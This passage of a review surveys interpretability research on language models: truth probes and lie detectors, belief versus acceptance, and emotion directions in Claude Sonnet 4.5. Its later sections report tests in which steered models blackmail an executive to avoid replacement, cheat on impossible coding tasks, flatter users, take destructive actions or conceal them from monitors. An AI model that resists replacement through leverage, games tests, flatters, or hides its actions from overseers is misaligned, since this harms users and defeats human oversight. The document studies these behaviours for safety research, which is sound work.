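Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11, which was the median across all pairs of tasks. Pairs of formal tasks had a median of 0.15, so there was no single region for grammar. The circuits for three story-tracking tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.27. These tasks were to identify who receives a bottle, what is in a box, and what colour an object on a table is.

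Hanna and colleagues also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another, with a score of 1 meaning it did as well as the full model. The median score was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but at most 0.05 between the two groups. This suggests some separation between grammar and other abilities, although all the scores are low. The three story-tracking tasks stood out much less on this measure, so there is only modest evidence that they share components.

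The study didn't test reasoning about minds, because models generally do poorly on such tasks and it is hard to find a circuit for something a model can't do. So the study can't show whether belief tracking belongs with the other story-tracking tasks. Sahin and colleagues' transfers between beliefs, photographs and code are more direct evidence that it does.

### Explaining the failures

Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account explains successes on simple stories. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on CausalToM when the stories did not say who could see whom, but 31% when they did. When the researchers added a third character, object and state, the three models they had analysed still succeeded on stories without these visibility statements, but none reliably solved stories with them. These results suggest that failures might begin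 at the step in their account that handles visibility, although stories with visibility statements are also longer and harder in other ways.

In Ullman's transparent-bag test, the model has to infer from the word "transparent" that the person can see the popcorn, whereas the CausalToM stories state who can see what. A model could have reliable lookbacks and still fail Ullman's test because it didn't make that inference.

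The failures with "thinks" have a better-supported explanation, since steering showed that the wording itself can push a model towards the wrong location. They also show that a model can be able to track what a character saw while other influences determine its answer. For the harder stories, researchers could copy the activations that represent visibility from a story the model gets right into one it gets wrong. If the answer improved, the visibility step was probably at fault. Sahin and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether the attention heads they identified affect answers to the varied stories that Sclar and colleagues generated, where the failures are worst.

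## Whether a model treats statements as true

A model can represent that Anna believes the cup is blue without itself marking "the cup is blue" as true or false. Researchers have looked for an internal state that marks statements this way. Such a state would be a candidate for belief, and it might reveal when a model writes something it represents as false.

### Two statements and a probe

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, illustrate the search with two statements, "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". Trained on the activations at the end of many labelled statements like these, a linear probe learns a direction $w$ for which the score

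$$s = w \cdot (h - \mu)$$

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Here $\mu$ is the average of the activation vectors $h$ over the training statements. Success on new statements could reflect truth or something that usually accompanies it.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made one of the first attempts. They reasoned that predicting text requires some information about truth, because a writer who has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to call it a misconception next. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, most of them made by filling in a right or wrong entry from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" or "is 34". They trained their probe, a small network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

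Probes that used a model's activations to classify statements as true or false averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same kind of probe averaged only 54% on vectors from the older model BERT, so the wording alone provided little information about whether a statement was true. When OPT-6.7b was asked directly, with a few worked examples, its accuracy also averaged 54%. Its activations therefore contained information that its answers didn't show.

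### Negated sentences

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann noticed that these statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences (recounted in Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024).

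Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark intervened on a model's activations as well as probing them. They asked the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true or false, shifted its activations along a direction thought to represent truth, and measured the probabilities of "True" and "False". These shifts could change the model's answer. But they also found that the direction sometimes differed between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities.

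Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in 2024, in which truth involves two directions. In simplified form,

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The other direction, $t_P$, separates them one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have $\tau p = +1$, so $t_P$ could be marking no more than that Paris and France belong together.

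A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum $t_G + t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

When $t_P$ is stronger, the gap is negative and the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. When the two are equally strong, the probe does no better than guessing on negated statements.

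*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found both directions in Llama 3.1 8B, but their relative strength varied by layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and $t_G$ for about 10%. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on such statements but ranked almost all negated ones the wrong way round, so testing on affirmative statements alone would not have revealed the problem. At layer 12, which Bürger and his colleagues had analysed, the two directions were about equal. By the middle layers $t_G$ dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. The two-direction account therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing.

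### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the four conditions an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. A state that wasn't accurate couldn't help explain why the model succeeds. The evidence for accuracy is good on plain factual statements. But researchers can test it only on settled facts, where many other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth.

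von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how much this matters. They had models answer questions in character, for example as a flat-earther, and placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play that character. They also wrote questions whose right answer broke an instruction. Told to add 7 and 6 and to answer in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]". The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe has them backwards.

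| What the probe learned from | Answers in character | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first three probes, from earlier work, had largely learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the last probe on data they designed to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score is unsurprising, but its success with the characters is real evidence. They expect other confusions to remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known confusions but still scored 0.171 on answers given in character.

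**Coherence** means that the state respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. More capable models do better on logic. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

Wording is a bigger problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. In ten models, probes became worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones as the text became less like ordinary English. New probes were trained on the altered statements, so the decline can't be due to probes failing to transfer from the original wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's own true-or-false judgements worsened more steeply than the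 probes' performance, so the model may have understood the altered text less well.

Some apparent incoherence comes from how a model has to express its answer. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then whether it was incorrect. A probe trained on the first question scored 0.815 on that question but only 0.650 on the second. They found a small set of directions, typically eight, along which the model's activations changed when the instructions changed but the proposed answer did not. Removing these directions from the probe raised its score on the second question to 0.802. The model's own replies to that question scored only 0.665, so the internal assessment was more reliable than the stated answer.

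**Uniformity** means that one method of reading the state works across subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but the probes did little better than chance when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user. Chat training seems to contribute to this failure. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on such cases before chat training and 0.62 after.

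A probe trained on all the domains together did well in each of them, so a general direction exists, but it isn't unique. Ying and colleagues extracted five such directions, all perpendicular to one another, and each separated true statements from false ones in every domain. These results don't show which of the directions, if any, the model relies on.

Uniformity is also weaker for harder statements. In Poulis and colleagues' experiments, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities were in a given country. A probe trained on the harder statements scored 0.82, so the information was present in another form. Their models had at most 9 billion parameters. Scale helps with detecting some lies but not all. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 31 open models and found that when a prompt told the models to lie, lie detectors worked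 better on the more capable ones. On 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

### Why use is the hardest condition

The fourth condition is that the model uses the state as a belief when it produces text. The equivalent test for grammar is simple, because if researchers change the state for "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect, because how a system uses a belief depends on its aims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest system and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

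Existing interventions mostly test whether a direction affects a model's verdicts about truth. Jang and colleagues added their direction at a middle layer, which raised the logit for "correct" relative to "incorrect" in all 14 combinations of model and dataset. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a more demanding test, in which a researcher pushes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper over an umbrella, the state affects its advice as well as the labels it gives to statements.

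Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it mixed factual truth with flattery. Still, there is less evidence that the general direction meets the use condition, even though it best meets the uniformity condition.

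This could be because a model represents concepts separately from choosing the next word. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) adapted circuit tracing to follow the features that lead to a probe's score, then compared this circuit with the one that leads to the next word. The separation was clearest for toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, where removing features found only in the probe's circuit cut the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing features found only in the output circuit changed the next word every time but barely changed the score. A model can therefore represent a quotation as toxic while writing a neutral sentence about it.

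The probe and output circuits separated less cleanly for truth. Removing the features specific to the probe lowered the truth score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word in 25% of cases. Removing the features that the two circuits shared lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the next word in 67% of cases. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the probe's own features didn't lower the truth score at all. Some of the separation follows from the method, since features outside the output circuit by definition have little traced influence on the next word. They could still affect a later sentence. The experiment explains how a truth probe could succeed without the model using the information the probe detects, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

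### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that a state that met all four conditions might still not be a belief, because it could be what the philosopher Michael Bratman called acceptance. To accept a claim is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. For example, someone handling a gun may accept that it is loaded while believing that it is unloaded.

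Acceptances guide behaviour, cover many subjects and have to be fairly consistent with one another, so they can pass the same tests as beliefs. But beliefs stay the same across contexts unless the evidence changes, while acceptances also vary with the practical stakes. A probe trained on statements about cities and chemical elements, where nothing is at stake, cannot detect that difference.

This objection applies to the way researchers have used probes so far. A probe could help to draw the distinction if the experiment varied the right things, though Friedman and Duede themselves call designing a suitable dataset a research task. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open the related question of whether the models have stable enough dispositions to act for their states to count as beliefs and desires.

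### Varying evidence and stakes

The experiment would vary the evidence and the stakes independently and record the model's answers and activations. For example, a model might read reports that a bridge is sound, from either one inspector or five who worked separately. It must then decide whether to send a vehicle across. The vehicle is either an empty cart pulled by a cable or a full school bus.

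| Measurement | More inspections, same vehicle | Bus instead of cart, same inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to cross | Yes more often | Yes less often |
| Internal marker for "the bridge is sound", if it is a belief | Moves towards true | Stays the same |
| Internal marker, if it is an acceptance | May move towards true | Moves towards false |

The decision alone can't settle the question, because a cautious person who is 95% sure the bridge is safe would also send the cart and hold back the bus. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the marker changes when the decision does. They could then copy the marker from the cart version into the bus version to see whether it affects the decision.

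The text would have to mention the vehicle before the statement about the bridge, or the vehicle couldn't affect the activations there. Mentioning a school bus also changes the text in ways unrelated to stakes, so the researchers would need controls like Jang and colleagues' to rule out directions that only track the wording.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, have carried out something close to the evidence half. They separate what a belief predicts from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, an ideal observer with no prior preference gives the next head a probability of

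$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimate of 0.5. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51.

Researchers gave nine models either a full record of 64 tosses or a summary of the counts, then added new tosses. The models should have given either form the weight of 64 observations. Depending on the model, the record received a weight of 20 to 53 and the summary 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a model first wrote out the counts, it gave both forms a weight of 58 to 67.

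They also steered models towards the prediction that a different record of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new tosses removed the steered prediction, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. Any intervention on truth directions may therefore change what a model answers without giving it a state that holds up against evidence as a belief would.

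Nothing was at stake in the coin tosses. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) provides a way to vary the stakes. It keeps a document fixed and changes only the sentence that describes the task. In the high-stakes version, a particular audience will rely on the text and the text carries professional authority. The low-stakes version has neither feature. Combining this method with varied evidence and a well-tested truth probe would provide most of what the bridge experiment needs.

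### Defining a concept and applying it

The gap between having information and using it also shows up in behaviour. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also apply it, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 55% of the time when recognising examples of it, 40% when writing new examples and 40% when editing existing ones.

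The models got roughly 28 of every 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. The reported figure is 55% because the researchers scaled it so that guessing would count as 100%. Mancoridis and colleagues call such cases Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. GPT-4o's failed ABAB rhyme is one of their examples.

Their argument assumes that people who can define a concept will rarely fail to apply it. This is plausible for rhyme schemes but less so for psychological biases, because students can often define a bias long before they can spot one. The tasks also require abilities beyond understanding the concept. For example, writing a rhyme requires information about how words sound, which a model has to pick up indirectly from text. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so failure rates may be much lower for current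 ones.

A failed application doesn't show which component is missing. In an open model that made the same rhyming mistake as GPT-4o, researchers could test whether a probe can detect the mismatch in the activations before the model writes the wrong word. If it can, the activations contained the information but the model didn't use it.

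## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

There is little evidence so far that truth directions drive what a model writes. The evidence is stronger for emotion concepts, though most of it comes from one model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model that Anthropic released in September 2025. They searched for directions corresponding to 171 emotion words, then tested whether these affect the model's choices and behaviour.

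### From stories to directions

Researchers at Anthropic had the model write short stories, each about a character who feels one of the emotions. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a rejected manuscript, for a total of 205,200. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

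They fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each one, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average for all the stories about emotion $e$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average across all the emotions, the direction for $e$ is

$$v_e = m_e - \bar{m}$$

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. To remove other unrelated variation, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the perpendicular directions $p_1, \dots, p_K$ along which these varied most, keeping enough to cover half the variation. They then took those directions out of each emotion direction:

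$$v_e^{\text{clean}} = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

For example, if the "gloomy" direction partly reflected long sentences, this step could remove that part, because neutral dialogues also vary in sentence length. It can't remove anything that varies only in emotional text. The main findings also held without this step.

A reading is how far the model's activations extend along one of these directions. In documents unrelated to the stories, each direction's highest readings came from passages that suited its emotion. The "desperate" direction also raises the logits of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt".

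### Changing only the dose

A direction that responded only to emotional vocabulary could pass those checks. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore used prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user has taken a varying dose of Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. They measured the directions' activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

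The wording is the same at every dose, so it can't account for the change in the readings. Whether a number of milligrams is alarming depends on the drug, so the readings must reflect how the model combined the two. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for more. The digits "1" and "8" made no systematic difference in the early layers, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for 8,000 mg.

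The second user expressed no fear, so the reading didn't simply reflect the user's mood. The test separates meaning from wording, but it doesn't establish whether the direction represents fear or danger, which usually appear together in stories.

### Choosing between activities

To connect the readings with behaviour, the researchers wrote 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful and engaging to aversive and unsafe. They paired every activity with every other and asked the model which of the two it would prefer. Each pair appeared in both orders, which made 4,032 questions. The two activities were labelled A and B, and the researchers counted the letter with the higher logit as the model's choice.

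They converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. On the usual scale, the probability that an activity rated $R_A$ beats one rated $R_B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

"Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

The researchers then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and took readings on the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Pleasant descriptions might raise both the "blissful" reading and the model's preference, so the correlation doesn't show that one affects the other.

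To test this, the researchers divided the activities into two groups of 32 and steered one group by adding an emotion direction to the activations on its words, at half the average size of the model's activations. They then repeated all the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

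The researchers did this with 35 emotions. For each one, they calculated the correlation between its reading and the original Elo scores, and the average change in Elo when they added its direction. These two numbers correlated at 0.85 across the emotions, so the readings predicted fairly well which directions would raise or lower preferences, and by how much. This would not be expected if the readings were just a by-product, or if strong steering were just causing a general disturbance.

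The 35 results are not independent of one another. Pleasant emotions have similar directions, so a single axis from bad to good could produce most of the 0.85 correlation. Steering on the words that name an activity might also change how the model interprets the activity, a possibility the researchers examine in an appendix.

### How the directions relate to one another

Directions for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar ways, while those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite ones. The axis along which the 171 directions vary most accounts for 26% of their variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, a dimension psychologists call valence. The second axis accounts for 15% and separates serene or reflective states from excited or angry ones, a dimension known as arousal. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions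 on the first axis correlated with rated valence at 0.81, and those on the second with rated arousal at 0.66.

Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, since simple word vectors might show a similar arrangement. Hollowell's later study of Google's Gemma 2 27B, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), supports their caution. Before the model's first layer had processed anything, the correlation was already 0.48 for valence, though only 0.18 for arousal.

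### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

The researchers also steered the model in tests of misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant called Alex, who learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. They ran this test on an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone. In another test, the model must write code that sums a list faster than is feasible. It can cheat by checking a few entries and applying a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a direction at 5% of the average size of its activations.

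| Test | No steering | Add "desperate" | Subtract "calm" | Subtract "desperate" | Add "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, one scenario | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheating, list-sum task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −10% to about 70% at +10%. With "calm", cheating fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range.

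Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a single good–bad axis can't explain all of this. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at lower strengths, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning showed fewer moral reservations.

The influence was not always visible in the model's text. When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated and its text contained outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added "desperate", it cheated just as often on the list-sum task, but its reasoning could look composed.

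The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while steering away from them made the model harsher. In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift".

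### One reading for each point in the text

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the directions mark whichever emotion matters for the current or coming words, so the "desperate" reading doesn't show how desperate the assistant has been throughout a conversation. In the blackmail scenario, it first rose when the model read the executive's panicked email, and rose again when Alex reasoned about its deadline. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, explains that the readings can follow a character while Claude writes a story and return to the assistant afterwards.

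In eight conversations where the user's mood differed from the tone of a suitable reply, readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings at the colon before the reply. The readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those in the reply. The model also uses two nearly perpendicular sets of directions, one for the emotions of whoever is speaking and one for those of the other person. Neither set is specific to the user or the assistant.

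The researchers also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion by training a probe to identify it even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions with 39% to 83% accuracy, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7% for random guessing. But in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

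The model can still recover an emotion mentioned earlier in a text. When a text mentions a calm friend and later refers to "her", the "calm" reading rises again at that word. Attention heads can retrieve this information from earlier in the text, much as they do with a character's beliefs. An assistant that seems upset throughout a conversation may therefore be retrieving the same concept repeatedly. A lasting state could also exist in a form that these probes can't detect.

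### Other models and other storytellers

Claude wrote the stories that the researchers used to find its emotion directions, so the directions might reflect Claude's own clichés about emotions. Replications on open models help test this, because researchers can have one model write the stories and another read them. The table gives the correlations with human ratings.

| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
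|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The second row is from Hollowell, who followed the original method as closely as its published details allowed. The last four are from *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), which used 9 stories per emotion instead of 1,200. The paper reports each correlation at its best layer, which somewhat inflates the results.

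The valence result holds whichever model writes the stories, but the arousal result is less secure. Both small models scored much higher on arousal when Gemma wrote the stories, perhaps because its stories describe intensity more clearly. Hollowell matched the original figure for arousal but doesn't count it as replicated, because the correlation fell to a median of 0.43 in random sets of 27 emotions.

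*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also reports that emotions are arranged by valence and arousal in three open models. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found that the pattern of similarities among 21 emotions correlated at 0.74 to 0.92 between five families of small models. But when Jeong varied details of a different extraction method, such as the layer and the number of samples, correlations within a single model were only 0.02 to 0.03. Two studies can therefore disagree because of their methods, even if they use the same model.

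These comparisons concern how the emotion directions are arranged. None repeats the experiments on preferences, blackmail or cheating, so the evidence that the directions affect such behaviour still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

### Side effects of steering

Steering can damage a model as well as change the target concept. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong steered nine small models and found that their text sometimes changed coherently and sometimes became repetitive or broke down. Sonnet 4.5 also behaved erratically at high steering strengths, as in its outburst to the whole company when steered towards "angry".

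General damage to the model doesn't easily explain the results at 5% strength, because adding and subtracting the same direction had opposite effects. If steering had merely impaired the model's judgement, both changes should have increased misconduct. Steering may still have altered something else that accompanies desperation, such as a sense of urgency.

Random directions provide a further control. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used existing texts labelled by emotion, rather than model-written stories, to find eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. They then removed these directions while the models classified tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.39 percentage points more in the smaller model, and 1.10 more in the larger, than when they removed random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount.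 On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, too small to distinguish reliably from chance. A probe using only the emotion readings classified tweets with about 90% accuracy, so these models seem to have much more emotional information than they need for this task. The result doesn't carry over directly to blackmail or cheating in a far larger model.

### Desperation or a shortage of options

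The researchers chose the 171 words, and their method will find some direction for each word whether or not the model organises its activations around emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the model instead represents features of situations, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. If so, an emotion direction would pick up part of that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering with the direction would still work, but through its overlap with the situational features.

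Peiris uses Anthropic's published results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding directions for positive emotions made that model take more destructive actions, while adding directions for negative emotions made it deliberate more and take fewer. The direction for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same restraining effect as "paranoia". Peiris argues that both may put the model into a cautious, risk-aware context. In one episode, the "satisfied" reading rose as the model presented an incorrect mathematical proof. Peiris finds this odd if the reading reflects an emotion, but people are often pleased with wrong proofs, so the episode doesn't settle whether it does.

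Peiris proposes deciding between the two accounts by taking emotion readings in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic reported that sparse-autoencoder features for concealment were active in those episodes, but it didn't report emotion readings. If the readings didn't change, monitoring them would miss an important kind of misconduct. That still wouldn't show that "desperate" is the wrong label in the cases where that direction does change behaviour. A more direct test would separate the emotion from the situation, using stories in which someone stays calm while their parachute fails or is terrified of a harmless moth.

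The direction's name matters less for predicting cheating than for predicting where else the same effect will appear. If the direction represents a shortage of options, it should affect a model playing chess from a lost position, even when nothing in the text suggests distress.

### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its representation of an emotion concept can lead it to behave somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They add that this doesn't imply Claude feels anything. Human emotions also involve the body and usually persist, whereas these representations apply equally to the assistant, the user and fictional characters.

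In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even describing Claude's emotions as "functional" is too strong. On their account, an emotion has two functions. It interprets a situation in light of its context, and it reorganises how the whole system processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions for a while. Neither function requires a body or conscious feeling. They see partial evidence of the first function in Claude but not of the second, and think the directions are better described as representations of emotion concepts. They also object that brain studies find no consistent pattern for each emotion, so a stable "afraid" direction looks more like the meaning of a word than like human fear.

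The finding that the readings are local supports them, because it gives no sign of a lasting change. But they go too far when they say that Claude's attention does not narrow. A transformer's attention patterns depend on its activations, which steering changes. Researchers could add the "desperate" vector and measure whether the attention heads concentrate on fewer parts of the text, and whether the effect lasts after the steering stops. A positive result would strengthen the case for functional emotions but would not show that the model feels anything, which is a question that needs other kinds of evidence, including assessments of consciousness.

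### Emotion readings in later system cards

Anthropic has since used emotion readings in system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. For Mythos Preview, it again compared them with Elo scores, this time for tasks that users might request. The strongest correlations were 0.50 for "awestruck" and −0.61 for "indifferent". Peiris notes that, across the models tested, preferred tasks went with higher arousal but not consistently with positive valence, which suggests engagement rather than pleasure. When the comparison was about which task would be most helpful, the highest correlation was 0.48, for "desperate". That probably reflects the plight of the users in those tasks rather than the model's mood, so interpreting these correlations depends heavily on how the comparison is worded.

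The readings also helped describe failures. In one transcript, a tool returned nothing in 847 consecutive attempts. The reading for "frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted its apology. The model had written "Desperate hack" in its code comments, so a reader could have seen much of this pattern from the text alone. More usefully, Anthropic reports that signs of negative emotion sometimes helped its staff find and fix badly framed training tasks.

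Anthropic has also proposed monitoring models in use and looking more closely when "desperate" or "panicked" readings surge. The Mythos Preview results suggest that this would miss destructive actions that accompany positive emotions. Hollowell found that the highest readings in Gemma usually came from passages that suited the emotion, but for 90 of the 171 emotions the single highest reading fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". A monitor should therefore average readings over passages instead of reacting to single tokens.

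The readings also depend on who seems to be asking the questions. According to *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, a commentary on the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, readings for joy and tranquillity rose, and those for sadness and fear fell, when an interview began by naming Anthropic's model welfare team. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3: Model Welfare*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns that using such readings in assessments could lead developers to optimise the readings themselves. A model might then show calmer readings without becoming less likely to cheat.

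## Procedures proposed for combining the two kinds of evidence

In all eight cases, researchers chose their tests largely to suit the system and the question. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have also proposed general procedures, which differ in where to begin and what counts as success.

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ is the time, and gets 76% because the formula ignores air resistance. Two scientists who know all this can still disagree about which program understands falling objects better. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in performing well would choose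 the table, while one who thinks it consists in having the right internal model would choose the equation and treat the score only as evidence. Questions about times that aren't in the table would favour the equation on either view, so part of the dispute is about which inputs to test.

### Proposals that start inside

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues for looking inside AI systems for propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals, which relate a system to a claim that can be true or false. Finding a system's concepts is not enough, he argues, because features for killing and for humans could both be active whether the system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system could represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something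 to bring about. Chalmers would consider the work successful if it produced a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. In a chess game, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of moving it there, and then the move.

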